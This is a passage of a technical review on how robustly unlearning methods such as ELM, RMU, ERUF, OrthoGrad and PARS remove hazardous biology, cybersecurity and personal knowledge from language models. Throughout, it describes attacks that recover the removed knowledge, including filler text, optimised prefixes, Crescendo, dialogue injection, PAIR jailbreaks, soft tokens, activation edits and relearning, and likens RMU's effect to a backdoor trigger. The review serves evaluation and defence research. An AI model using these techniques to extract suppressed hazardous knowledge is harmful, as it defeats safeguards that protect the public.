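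ELM was the clear exception. On Zephyr-7B, Hindi filler raised its output accuracy to 57.3%, recovering about three quarters of the accuracy ELM had removed. The original model scored 66.5% on the plain questions. Hindi filler also raised logit accuracy to between 47% and 59% on all five ELM models for which Jang and colleagues give full results.

The language of the filler was only part of the cause. English and Latin filler each raised the Zephyr model's score from about 30% to 40%. Translating the question into Hindi left the score at 29%, but a 7-billion-parameter model may be unable to answer many Hindi questions even without ELM, so this result doesn't show that ELM blocks them.

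### Why ELM was vulnerable

ELM, short for Erasure of Language Memory, trains a model to write about a subject as if it knew little about it. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, get the training target from the model itself. They run the original model on a hazardous text three times: on its own, after a prefix that presents the writer as an expert, and after one that presents the writer as a novice. For each possible next token x, the target probability is

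P′(x) ∝ P(x) · (P(x | novice) / P(x | expert))^η

where η sets the strength of the edit. Suppose the next word is either a technical term or a vague one, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The expert prefix changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, and the novice prefix to 0.4 and 0.6. With η = 1, the formula gives the technical term a weight of 0.6 × 0.4/0.8 = 0.3 and the vague word a weight of 0.4 × 0.6/0.2 = 1.2. The target probabilities are therefore 20% and 80%.

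Gandikota and colleagues set η to 500, which gives nearly all the probability to the tokens that the novice prefix favours most. They train small adapters in layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr to match this target on hazardous texts and to match the original model's predictions on retain texts. An extra loss keeps smaller models fluent. Zephyr's biology score fell from 64.4% to 29.7%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 56.6%.

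Their own checks made the removal look thorough. Linear probes found almost no trace of the correct answers at any layer, and a gradient-based search of more than 5,000 steps found no string of tokens that would make the model start answering a hazardous question. That search tested for a written answer, while the filler test measures the choice among four letters. Even so, the search's failure was clearly a poor predictor of what ordinary filler text could do.

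With the Hindi filler added, probes could also read the answers from ELM's activations again. Jang and colleagues conclude that ELM suppresses knowledge at the output level, but the low probe accuracy without filler suggests that the adapters act earlier. More likely, the adapters stop the model from retrieving the knowledge when a prompt resembles the training texts, and do this less well after an unfamiliar prefix. Jang and colleagues suggest that the way Hindi text splits into tokens may disrupt the learned suppression, but leave testing this to future work. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated ELM only in English.

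PB&J has less of this weakness if it applies its projections to every activation, whatever the prompt. RMU depends on detecting the forget topic, yet it also resisted the filler, perhaps because its edit responds to a wider range of contexts than ELM's. Testing both edits on the same texts, and measuring how far each moves the activations with and without filler, would help to check this explanation.

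### Answer format can imitate recovery

RMU often makes a model produce gibberish, so many of its answers to multiple-choice questions aren't valid letters. In Jang and colleagues' test of Zephyr, only 37% of the RMU model's answers to the plain questions were in a valid format. The score therefore depends heavily on how the tester handles the invalid answers.

| Scoring rule | Plain questions | Latin filler |
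|---|---|---|
| Invalid answers count as wrong | 14.3% | 19.3% |
| Invalid answers receive the 25% expected from guessing | 30.1% | 32.4% |
| Highest logit among the four letters | 30.2% | 33.4% |
| Valid answers only | 38.7% | 40.6% |

If invalid answers are counted as wrong, Latin filler raised RMU's accuracy by a third. Most of that rise came from the model answering in a valid format more often, 47% of the time instead of 37%. Even if accuracy on valid answers had stayed at 38.7%, the score would have risen to 18.3%. Jang and colleagues suspect that this explains many earlier reports of recovered knowledge.

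When the RMU model gave an invalid answer, the letter with the highest logit was correct only 25.2% of the time, so forcing the model to choose a letter would recover nothing. Bad formatting therefore does not seem to be hiding knowledge, even though the model scored 38.7% on its valid answers. Those answers probably come from questions that the edit disrupted less. Even on those questions, the score need not reflect knowledge of biology, since always picking the longest option scores 46% on the full set.

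Answer format explains little of ELM's rise in accuracy. ELM gave valid answers about 90% of the time across the rewordings, and its logit accuracy rose almost exactly as much as its output accuracy.

### Removing a person by activation signature

A person is harder to remove than a fixed answer, because a prompt can refer to someone by nickname, profession or famous work. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) tried to remove ten famous singers and one band. Their method, ERUF, first rescales all activations to a standard spread. It then finds a direction for each target by subtracting the average activation on other prompts, mostly about the other musicians, from the average on prompts about the target.

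ERUF then attenuates the component along that direction, but only when it is unusually large. If z is the number of standard deviations by which the component exceeds its average, the strength of the attenuation is

σ(1.6(z − 3))

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The attenuation acts at 4% of its full strength when z = 1, 50% when z = 3 and 96% when z = 5. This protects unrelated prompts, but a roundabout reference that produces a small component gets through almost unchanged.

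Mahmood and colleagues apply the attenuation temporarily to generate suppressed answers, then train an adapter to prefer those to the original ones. The training also lowers the probability of the original facts and of the tokens in the target's name. They tested this method on Llama-3.1-8B with several kinds of adversarial prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Recovery before | Recovery after |
|---|---|---|
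| Mixed queries | 39.8% | 5.0% |
| Direct request for a profile | 77.1% | 12.9% |
| Clues about relationships | 79.0% | 15.5% |
| Description without the name | 69.7% | 21.3% |
| Name masked out | 40.0% | 21.7% |
| Alias instead of the name | 88.9% | 22.5% |
| Conversation over several turns | 41.9% | 23.5% |
| Other languages | 84.5% | 32.8% |
| Instructions that press for an answer | 69.7% | 34.1% |
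| All prompts | 63.89% | 20.15% |

ERUF reduced recovery for every kind of prompt but did not eliminate it. After the edit, recovery was lowest for what Mahmood and colleagues call mixed queries, which had also recovered the least before it. Recovery was next lowest for direct requests, which are closest to the English questions that the researchers used to find the directions. It remained highest for other languages and for prompts that pressed the model to answer. This would be expected if some wordings use directions that the fit missed.

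A separate benchmark, RWKU, gives similar evidence for four of the singers. Overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.74 to 0.36 on ordinary questions, but only from 0.79 to 0.60 on fill-in-the-blank sentences. ERUF's own prompts were questions and requests, with no fill-in-the-blank sentences.

Four other unlearning methods had overall recovery rates of 54% to 75%, three of them higher than the unedited model's. Unlearning is unlikely to have taught those models more about the singers. The percentages for direct requests correspond to 70 prompts for ERUF and the unedited model but 66 for the other methods, so the test sets may have differed. The comparison between ERUF and the unedited model is therefore more reliable than the comparison between ERUF and the other methods.

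The method also failed, less visibly, on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The model never named the target, but words associated with it became three times as likely in the first ten tokens of an answer. On the 8-billion-parameter model, ERUF sometimes suppressed knowledge of related musicians that the model was supposed to keep. Mahmood and colleagues describe their results as evidence of attenuation rather than irreversible deletion.

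### Clean and adversarial questions on ToFU

Invented facts make recovery easier to judge, because a model can't have learned them anywhere else. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on ToFU's 200 invented authors, then made it forget two of them with one of four methods: RMU, NPO, SimNPO (a simpler version of NPO), or AltPO, which adds training on plausible alternative answers.

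They first measured Forget Quality, a standard ToFU score that compares the unlearned model with one never trained on the two authors. The score is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models, based on the probabilities each model gives to correct and incorrect answers to each question. A value near 1 means only that the test found no difference, and with 40 questions it could easily miss one.

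For the adversarial test, another language model rewrote each question using eight strategies, including role-play, claims of authority and passages to complete, and tried again when an attempt failed. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack. Before unlearning, the attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time.

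| Method | Forget Quality | All attacks | Direct requests | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 70.0% |

Much of what Gupta and colleagues present as a gap between clean and adversarial questions must come from the measurements, because direct requests worked better than the average attack for three of the four methods. These requests do little more than ask for the full factual answer. Forget Quality compares probabilities for prepared answers, while the attack score is based on what the model writes.

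The judge also makes mistakes that inflate the success rate. When one of the researchers checked ten answers by hand, the judge was right about seven. It counted two false answers as leaks, including one that gave an author's parents the wrong professions but had the same sentence structure as the correct answer. A model never trained on the authors might produce many such answers. Without that model's attack score for comparison, we can't tell how much of the 73% to 84% is recovered knowledge.

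Some of the recovered information certainly survived unlearning. After AltPO, the model correctly stated that one author had won the Prix Goncourt, and after NPO it reproduced a long sentence about the other author's parents word for word. The paper's main example is less convincing because SimNPO's model gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Al-Kuwaiti, which it could have guessed from the name.

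Translation seemed to recover very little, but the test may have missed some leaks. Gupta and colleagues asked the same questions in seven other languages and counted only 2.95% of the answers as leaks. They measured this by word overlap instead of using the judge, and a correct answer in Arabic shares almost no words with an English reference. If the references were in English, that would help explain why the leak rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

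## Testing recovery with worked examples and optimised prefixes

A tester can also put other text in front of a question without rewording it, which is how meaningless filler got past ELM. Worked examples are a more deliberate addition, in which the prompt begins with a few other questions and their correct answers. They show the model what kind of answer to give, and they may trigger the same computation that the model used for such questions before unlearning.

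An optimised prefix is a string of tokens that a program finds by search. With access to the model's weights, the program can calculate how each change to the prefix would affect the model's answers, whereas a person rewording a question has to guess. The program keeps the changes that make correct answers more likely on a few sample questions, and the tester then puts the finished prefix before every question in the benchmark. The prefix need not make sense to people. Unlearning research often uses a search method called enhanced GCG, which also favours prefixes that bring the unlearned model's activations close to the original model's.

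### Why the highest score matters

Different tests can give very different results for the same model. Diamant and colleagues used a method called OrthoGrad to make Llama-3-8B forget hazardous biology. The model then scored 62% on WMDP's biology questions with an optimised prefix, but only 25% after either of two scripted conversations. The figure to report is the highest score over all the tests, because someone who wants the knowledge needs only one method that works. The average of the three scores, 37%, would make the removal look mostly successful.

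Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, argue the same for private data. They varied only the language and script of the queries, and found that forgetting differed substantially across them. Earlier, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tested a model trained to forget Harry Potter. The model did well on the measure its designers had used, but its gap from the original model was smaller on trivia questions.

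A tester should take the maximum over whole tests, not over single questions. If a four-option question counted as recovered whenever the model answered it correctly in any of three tests, a model that guessed afresh each time would score 1 − 0.75³ = 58%. The best of its three whole-test scores on 1,273 questions would average only about 26%. The success rates that Gupta and colleagues report for ToFU are closer to a maximum over single questions, because their attacker retried each question on which the attack failed.

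### How WMDP++ works

Diamant and colleagues built WMDP++, which adds two things to WMDP. The first is a set of near-neighbour questions, which are safe but close to the hazardous subject. GPT-5.2 sorted the hazardous questions into 25 categories for biology and 25 for cybersecurity, then wrote four safe, expert-level questions for each category. A human expert checked the 100 cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the 100 on biology.

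The biology questions are probably easier than intended. The original Llama-3-8B answered all 100 correctly, although it scored only 75% on MMLU's high-school and college biology. The wrong options may have been easy to rule out. A large drop in accuracy on these questions is still a real loss, but perhaps not of expert knowledge.

The second addition is a set of three attempts to extract the forgotten knowledge. One uses an optimised prefix. Another, Crescendo, leads up to the question over several turns of conversation. The third, the dialogue injection attack, adds a made-up earlier conversation in which the model has already agreed to answer. All three end with the ordinary multiple-choice question and take the letter with the highest logit as the answer, so answers in an invalid format can't distort the score. The worst-case score is the highest of the three.

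Diamant and colleagues also preceded the questions with contexts that varied in how close they were to the hazardous subject. The contexts were either paragraphs (from Wikipedia, the retain set or the forget set) or worked examples (from MMLU biology, the near-neighbour questions or WMDP itself). Examples from WMDP represent a user who already knows part of the subject and wants to learn more.

### Similar direct scores, different worst cases

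The table shows the biology results for five unlearning methods, in percent.

| Model | Method | Direct questions | Worst case | MMLU biology | Near-neighbour questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 69.1 | – | 74.7 | 100 |
| | RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 37.9 | 26 |
| | ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 66.3 | 48 |
| | NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 36 |
| | SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 41.9 | 29 |
| | OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 38 |
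| Zephyr-7B | None | 65.9 | – | 72.0 | 98 |
| | RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 69.2 | 47 |
| | ELM | 26.6 | 54.1 | 46.3 | 28 |
| | NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 37.4 | 26 |
| | SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 60.1 | 67 |
| | OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 57.7 | 36 |

On Llama, ranking the five methods by their scores on direct questions would have been misleading. RMU and SimNPO look equally good on those questions, at 25% and 26%, but their worst-case scores are 28% and 60%. ELM has the highest direct score but the second-lowest worst-case score.

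RMU resisted recovery on Llama, but near-neighbour accuracy fell from 100% to 26%, about chance. SimNPO's accuracy on those questions fell to a similar 29%, yet the prefix still recovered most of the hazardous knowledge. RMU did less damage on Zephyr, where near-neighbour accuracy fell to 47% and MMLU biology fell by only three points, while the worst case stayed at 36%.

Some of the damage to Llama may come from how Diamant and colleagues tuned RMU. For Zephyr they used a model from RMU's designers, but they trained the Llama version themselves, and its score on all of MMLU fell from 60% to 40%. The RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Che and colleagues tested had a similar biology score but still got 59% on MMLU.

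In a more extreme example from the cybersecurity results, RMU held Llama to 27% in the worst case, but the model's MMLU score was 23%, so it could no longer answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. With OrthoGrad, the score rose from 28% to 40%, close to the original model's 44%.

The worst-case score also leaves out some of the tests. SimNPO on Zephyr scored 46% on direct questions, higher than with any jailbreak, and ELM on Zephyr scored 56% with worked examples, above its reported worst case of 54%. A complete worst-case score would be the highest score across all the tests, including direct questions.

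### How OrthoGrad works

*Go Beyond Your Means* (Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues, 2025) introduces OrthoGrad, a method designed for developers who have only a small retain set. It projects weight changes instead of activations. Changing the weights along the forget set's gradient g, the direction that raises loss on that set fastest, makes the model worse on the forget set, but also on any retain example whose gradient points partly in the same direction as g.

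OrthoGrad computes a separate gradient for each retain example in a batch. A QR decomposition turns these into perpendicular directions q₁, …, qₖ, and the method subtracts the part of g that lies along them:

g⊥ = g − Σ ⟨g, qᵢ⟩qᵢ

A very small step along g⊥ increases the forget loss but leaves the loss on each of the k retain examples unchanged. Earlier methods projected out only the average retain gradient, which protects individual examples less. Suppose two retain examples have gradients (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), and g = (1, 1, 1). Their average is (0, 1, 0), and projecting that out of g leaves (1, 0, 1). A small step in that direction raises the loss on the first example as much as it lowers the loss on the second. Projecting out both gradients leaves (0, 0, 1), which affects neither loss. OrthoGrad then adds a second step that lowers the average retain loss.

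This projection protects the retain set, much as OBU's projection protects harmless questions. It doesn't require the model to lose information about the forget set, because any weight change that increases the forget loss is enough. That may be why a prefix could undo so much of the effect. Ethan Fetaya co-wrote both papers, so rivalry probably doesn't explain the poor result, although Shamsian and colleagues had tested the method on images and speech instead of hazardous knowledge.

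### When worked examples help

Worked examples brought back a lot of knowledge only for ELM on Zephyr. The table shows the accuracy of all the Zephyr models on the hazardous biology questions, in percent.

| Method | No examples | MMLU biology examples | Near-neighbour examples | WMDP examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 63.6 | 64.2 | 65.0 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 28.6 | 24.4 | 24.9 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 39.7 |
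| NPO | 25.3 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 26.6 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 28.8 | 26.6 | 26.6 |

The examples furthest from the hazardous subject raised ELM's score most. If the examples had worked by supplying facts, those from WMDP should have raised it most. School and college biology contains few of the answers, so most of the gain must have come from knowledge still in the model. The pattern also fits the filler results, since ELM's adapters seem to work less well on prompts unlike their training texts. On Llama, though, ELM's score rose by at most 6 points.

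The low scores of the other four methods are not evidence of removal, because the examples also stopped the models from answering safe questions. SimNPO on Zephyr scored 67% on the near-neighbour questions without examples and exactly 25% with them. Identical scores also recur across the results. The RMU and SimNPO versions of Llama both scored 24.67% on the hazardous questions (314 correct out of 1,273) with each of two sets of examples. These models most likely chose the same letter every time, in which case their scores don't measure what they know.

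Ren and colleagues describe a similar effect in models unlearned with gradient ascent. When a prompt combines a question from the forget set with an ordinary one, these models often fail at both. They conclude that the models have learned to recognise the forgotten material and to answer badly whenever it appears. Worked examples on the subject could strengthen that reaction instead of bypassing it.

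### What the results imply for projection

None of the five methods simply projects out a concept subspace, so their scores can't predict how well a projection would resist the same tests. But a method with a direct score near 25% can have a worst-case score of either 28% or 62%, so a projection with a low direct score needs the same tests before anyone can say it removed the concept.

A successful prefix would also have a different explanation under projection than under RMU or ELM, where it may prevent the edit from taking effect. If a developer projects out a subspace after every addition to the residual stream, no prefix can put anything back into it, so recovery would mean that the model can reach the answer through other directions. If the developer projects at only one layer, later layers can write the concept back into the subspace, and a prefix might cause them to do so.

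### Prompts that give away the answer

A prompt can also raise the score by supplying the missing knowledge. Diamant and colleagues tried a fourth jailbreak, PAIR, in which another language model writes a prefix for each question and revises it until it works. For a question about which substance whooping cough vaccines do not contain, the prefix named the substance. For another about how the bacterium evades vaccines, the prefix mentioned changes in its surface proteins, which points to the right option without stating it. The researchers found a way to detect direct answers but not hints, and left PAIR out of the results.

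*On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) requires that such contexts not reveal or identify the forgotten target, though they may be related to it. A context can still hint at the target by describing its attributes.

A single prefix for all questions can't contain a readable hint for each one, but Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that it could encode the answers. A prefix of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. They estimate that the answers to 55% of the biology questions require about 1,430 bits. In principle, fewer than 400 bits would be enough to reach 55% accuracy, because guessing already gets a quarter of the answers right.

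To test this, Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then searched for a prefix using that model and seven of the questions. The prefix raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, and they conclude that a prefix can inject knowledge. However, the answers to seven questions amount to only 14 bits, and it is unclear how the search would have extracted hundreds more from the memorising model. The prefix may instead have helped the original model use what it knew, or encouraged a shortcut such as choosing the longest option. A comparison with a prefix found using a model without the extra training would have helped to separate these explanations.

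Accuracy rose by 14 points even in a model that had never undergone unlearning, so a rise of that size is weak evidence of recovery. SimNPO and OrthoGrad on Llama rose much more, by 34 and 35 points. Their worst-case scores of 60% and 62% also exceed the 50–55% that three much larger models scored when O'Brien and colleagues gave them only the answer options. Shortcuts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise.

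Multiple-choice scores may still overstate what a user could obtain. In another test by Feng and colleagues, an optimised prefix gave 53.9% accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but only 26.3% when they judged the model's open-ended answers. WMDP++ uses only the first method.

### Soft tokens

A soft token is a vector that a tester feeds into the model in place of a token's usual vector. It doesn't have to correspond to any word, so the search can adjust its numbers freely. Using soft tokens requires white-box access, and it isn't prompted recovery in the strict sense because the input isn't text. Researchers have used soft tokens to extract supposedly forgotten information from unlearned models.

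Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether such a result shows that a model has kept the knowledge. For each question about ToFU's invented authors, they searched for soft tokens that would make Llama-2-7B produce the correct answer, and counted how many they needed. The average was 2.95 for a model trained on the facts, and between 3.06 and 3.40 for models that had then been put through one of seven unlearning methods. It was 3.07 for the original model, which had never seen the facts. None of the differences was statistically significant.

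The soft tokens must have supplied the answers to the original model, so the same success with an unlearned model is not evidence that it remembers them. Chen and colleagues also used a single soft token to make a model produce 150 random characters. With 94 possible characters, that string contains 150 × log₂ 94 ≈ 980 bits, while an ordinary token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold at most 15 bits.

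Another problem, besides capacity, is that Chen and colleagues' search directly targets the answer it is supposed to extract, so the tester must already know that answer. This objection applies less to WMDP++ because the search uses a sample of the questions and the tester then applies one prefix to the whole set.

### Teaching the concept in the prompt

A user can also explain a forgotten concept to the model in plain language. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) describe a model that has perfectly forgotten tigers but still knows about cats, size and stripes. If a prompt defines a tiger as a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. Removing size and stripes as well would damage what it knows about zebras. Even a model retrained without any mention of tigers could learn the concept from the prompt, so Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers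 also need to filter prompts and answers.

This is a weakness for a developer trying to prevent misuse, but it is not evidence of failed unlearning for an auditor who wants to know what the weights still contain.

A passage that contains the answer can still help an auditor detect suppression. O'Brien and colleagues gave models the abstract of a biology paper, followed by a question about it. Models pretrained on filtered data could use the abstract, but models that had undergone circuit breaking often failed to. This failure may be useful protection, but a model that only lacked the knowledge would have found the answer in the abstract, so the failure suggests that circuit breaking makes the model avoid the subject. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) treats the inability to use legitimately supplied information as a fault that unlearning methods should correct.

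### A control that never learned the material

The best way to tell recovery from reintroduction is to give the same prompt to a model that never learned the material. If its score rises as high as the unlearned model's, the prompt may have supplied everything. For hazardous biology, the closest thing to such a control is the set of models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text. These scored 40–41% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 52.8% for the same kind of model trained on unfiltered text. The filtered models scored 34–35% on the 868 questions that are harder to guess from the options.

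An ignorant model can therefore score about 40% on this test. An unlearned model at 25% has probably lost some of its ability to take tests as well as its knowledge of biology, and a prefix that raises it to 40% may restore only the former. A fairer measure of recovery is

R = (A_unlearned − A_control) / (A_original − A_control)

where each A is a model's accuracy with the same prompt. R is 0 if the unlearned model does no better than the control and 1 if it matches the original. Suppose the control for Llama-3-8B would score 40% and the original model 69%. OrthoGrad's worst case would then mean that the prefix recovered 77% of the knowledge, and ELM's that it recovered 31%. With chance accuracy in place of the control, the figures would be 85% and 55%. These numbers are only illustrative, because the filtered models are weaker than Llama-3-8B and WMDP++ includes no such control. Diamant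 and colleagues also give no jailbreak scores for the original models.

As a control, O'Brien and colleagues gave two of their models extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after filtering out hazardous biology. Accuracy on the 868 questions rose by 2.1 points for the unfiltered model and 2.0 for a filtered one. Since both gained about equally, the training probably improved their test-taking rather than their recall.

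With 16 worked examples in the prompt, the filtered models scored higher than the circuit-breaking models, even though further training later showed that the circuit-breaking models had more hazardous knowledge to recover. With an optimised prefix, the filtered models scored lower on average. A high score with worked examples is therefore not a reliable measure of how much a model knows unless the tester compares it with a control.

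Training a large model twice is expensive, but invented facts allow a cheaper control. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) uses this approach with small and medium-sized models. Each model learns two sets of invented facts, one to forget later and one to retain, while a twin goes through the same training without the first set. Training several twins also shows how much they differ by chance.

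However, models can sometimes guess invented facts. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, which predates ToFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors in ToFU. Its accuracy then improved significantly on questions about other authors, although nothing in its training mentioned them. The questions evidently share patterns that reveal some of the answers. Worked examples from the same benchmark could also teach a model those patterns, so a tester needs to know how the twin scores with the same examples.

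## What stronger tests show about a removal that resists prompts

Knowledge can remain in a model even when a prompt fails to recover it. A control can't detect this, because it only guards against counting knowledge that the prompt itself supplied. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, which lowered its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.5% to 28.0%. With an optimised prefix, the model scored 27.4%, but after an edit to its activations, it scored 61.2%.

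The edit comes from Łucki, Wei and colleagues' *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025). The edit recovered 91% of the lost accuracy without further training, so it probably did not teach the model biology.

A prompt test gives only a lower bound on what someone could recover. The plain questions and the prefix showed that the model could reach at least 28.0%. The edit raised that bound to 61.2%, although the model contained the same knowledge in both tests. Prompts had also done little against RMU on Zephyr in WMDP++, where the worst case was 36%. The prompt results still matter if users can only send text to a hosted model, but 61.2% is more relevant if the developer publishes the weights.

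### Trigger words in harmless questions

RMU's effect on harmless questions may help explain how the knowledge survived. Dang and colleagues took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the forget set. This should make most questions slightly easier, because a virus is an implausible answer. The original model's accuracy did rise, from 58.4% to 59.8%, but the RMU model's fell from 56.8% to 47.3%. With a version of NPO, accuracy fell further, from 55.8% to 29.4%.

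Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model and sets off with a trigger. In RMU, words from the forget texts become triggers that disrupt the model's activations. On this account, the knowledge stays in the weights but the disruption keeps the model from using it, which would explain why an edit could bring nearly all of it back. The disruption alone doesn't prove that the knowledge remains, since a model could lose its knowledge of biology and also be disrupted by the name of a virus.

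Their relearning experiment is better evidence. They trained unlearned models on 5 to 1,000 texts from the cybersecurity forget set, and accuracy recovered on the biology questions as well. Cybersecurity texts are unlikely to teach virology, so the training must have restored access to knowledge the models already had.

To protect harmless questions, Dang and colleagues add a small random vector δ to the target for retain texts. The second term of RMU's loss becomes

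α‖h(x_r) − (h₀(x_r) + δ)‖²

This makes the model less sensitive to small disturbances. It raised the RMU model's accuracy on the altered MMLU questions from 47.3% to 52.3%, while the average WMDP score rose only from 28.2% to 29.8%. Dang and colleagues say the noise cancels a trigger's effect with high probability, but their formula never gives a probability above 50%. The noise also doesn't make the removal any deeper, and models trained with it relearned the hazardous material faster.

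### Answers in the hidden layers

A model's activations can contain an answer that its output doesn't reveal. After the last layer, a matrix called the decoder turns the activation into a score for each possible token. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the token probabilities unchanged. Suppose the activation is (x₁, x₂) and there are two tokens, with scores x₂ + x₁ and x₂ − x₁. Since x₂ adds the same amount to both scores, it doesn't affect the probabilities. If x₂ is 1 when a secret is true and −1 when it is false, someone could read the secret from the activation but not from the output.

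Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, generalise this. Let v be a direction, and let ε measure how unequally a step along v changes the token scores. Let m be the average extent along v for a given value of the secret, and τ² the variance of the noise around it. Under some assumptions about that noise, they prove that

information in the output ≤ ε² Var(m)

information in the activation ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)

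where N, the entropy power, measures how spread out m is. Since ε appears only in the first formula, training can reduce the leak in the output to zero without changing what the activation contains. The second bound is useful only if m varies continuously. For a secret with a few possible values, such as a multiple-choice answer, N is zero and the bound is empty, although the example above shows that the gap can still exist. The theorem also says only that such hiding is possible, so Reisizadeh and colleagues went on to look for it.

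They trained a new decoder for each layer, starting from the model's own. Each decoder was trained to produce the answers to 80% of the forget questions from that layer's activations, then tested on the other 20%. Each is essentially a single matrix, unlike the nonlinear probes that can defeat linear erasure, but it produces free text instead of choosing a label. When asked in which year a comedian had hosted a party, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, while the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005.

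On hazardous biology, the decoders recovered more from an RMU version of Zephyr than from versions unlearned with NPO or SimNPO, although the RMU version had the lowest multiple-choice score of the three. Earlier linear probes had found little in the RMU version's hidden layers, but those probes only predicted an answer letter, and an edit can disrupt that prediction without removing the content of the answer.

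Some of the recovered text may come from the decoders themselves. A decoder for Zephyr has about 131 million parameters, enough to learn a lot from the training questions. Testing on other questions limits this problem, but ToFU has 20 questions about each author, and facts learned from one question can help answer another. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not run the decoders on a model that had never learned the material, which would have measured how much of the text the decoders supply.

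### Training against the decoders

Their remedy, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), makes the hidden layers part of the unlearning objective. It trains decoders at several layers to read the forget texts as well as they can, and changes the model to make them fail:

L = L_forget + αL_retain − β × (average loss of the best decoders)

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on news articles, scored by word overlap with the correct text. Relearning means 75 training steps on a small part of the forget set. SAM is a variant of NPO that trains the model to withstand small changes to its weights.

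| Test | Original | NPO | SAM | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article text | 56.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Article text after relearning | – | 41.5 | 41.3 | 26.8 |
| Facts from the articles | 63.7 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 40.1 |
| Facts after relearning | – | 50.1 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| Facts, with 64 sampled answers | 96.4 | 90.9 | 83.3 | 80.6 |
| Facts to retain | 55.2 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 41.7 |

Before relearning, the three unlearned models appear to withhold the articles equally well. After relearning, PARS scores 35% lower than SAM on the text and 10% lower on the facts. Reisizadeh and colleagues report these reductions as 61% and 19%, but those figures don't match their own results.

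PARS still leaks a lot when someone asks the same question 64 times without any special wording, though that many attempts also give a model many chances to guess a short answer. On ToFU, relearning erased PARS's advantage over NPO. On a measure of correct answers, PARS rose from 13.0 to 20.4 and NPO from 18.6 to 20.4. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not test PARS on WMDP, so it is unclear whether it would prevent the kind of recovery seen with RMU on Zephyr.

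PARS may also overshoot. One test measures how predictable a text is to the model, and a high score suggests that the text was in its training data. On ToFU, the original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. A model that had never seen the texts would be unlikely to score that low, so someone might be able to use the score to infer what the developer removed.

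### Why retraining reverses some changes first

Relearning doesn't reverse every change equally fast. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied this in Llama-3.1-8B. They computed the principal components of its activations on forget texts. A few dominant components hold most of the variance, and thousands of minor ones hold very little each. For each component v, they measured how much of the change retraining reversed:

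recovery = ⟨h_u − h_r, v⟩ / ⟨h_u − h_o, v⟩

Here h_o is the original activation, h_u the activation after unlearning, and h_r the activation after retraining. If the extent along v falls from 10 to 2 after unlearning and rises to 9 after retraining, recovery is 7/8.

Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change to them. Recovery was much lower along the minor components. This pattern held for gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. The recovery ratios for minor components are less reliable because unlearning barely changed those components, and the formula divides by that change.

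A single linear layer shows why variance might matter. Suppose unlearning has changed the layer's response to component k by an amount eₖ, and activations have variance σₖ² along that component. The average squared error in the layer's output is then the sum of all the terms σₖ²eₖ². Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies eₖ by 1 − 2ησₖ². After T steps, retraining has reversed a fraction of roughly

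1 − exp(−2ησₖ²T)

Xiao and colleagues derive a formula of the same form for changes in activations. If a dominant component has variance 100 and a minor one has variance 1, training that reverses 99% of the change along the dominant component reverses only 4.5% of the change along the minor one. Reversing 99% along the minor component would take 100 times as many steps. They add that minor components mostly carry details of individual texts, so an attacker's texts may contain little that helps restore the details of other texts.

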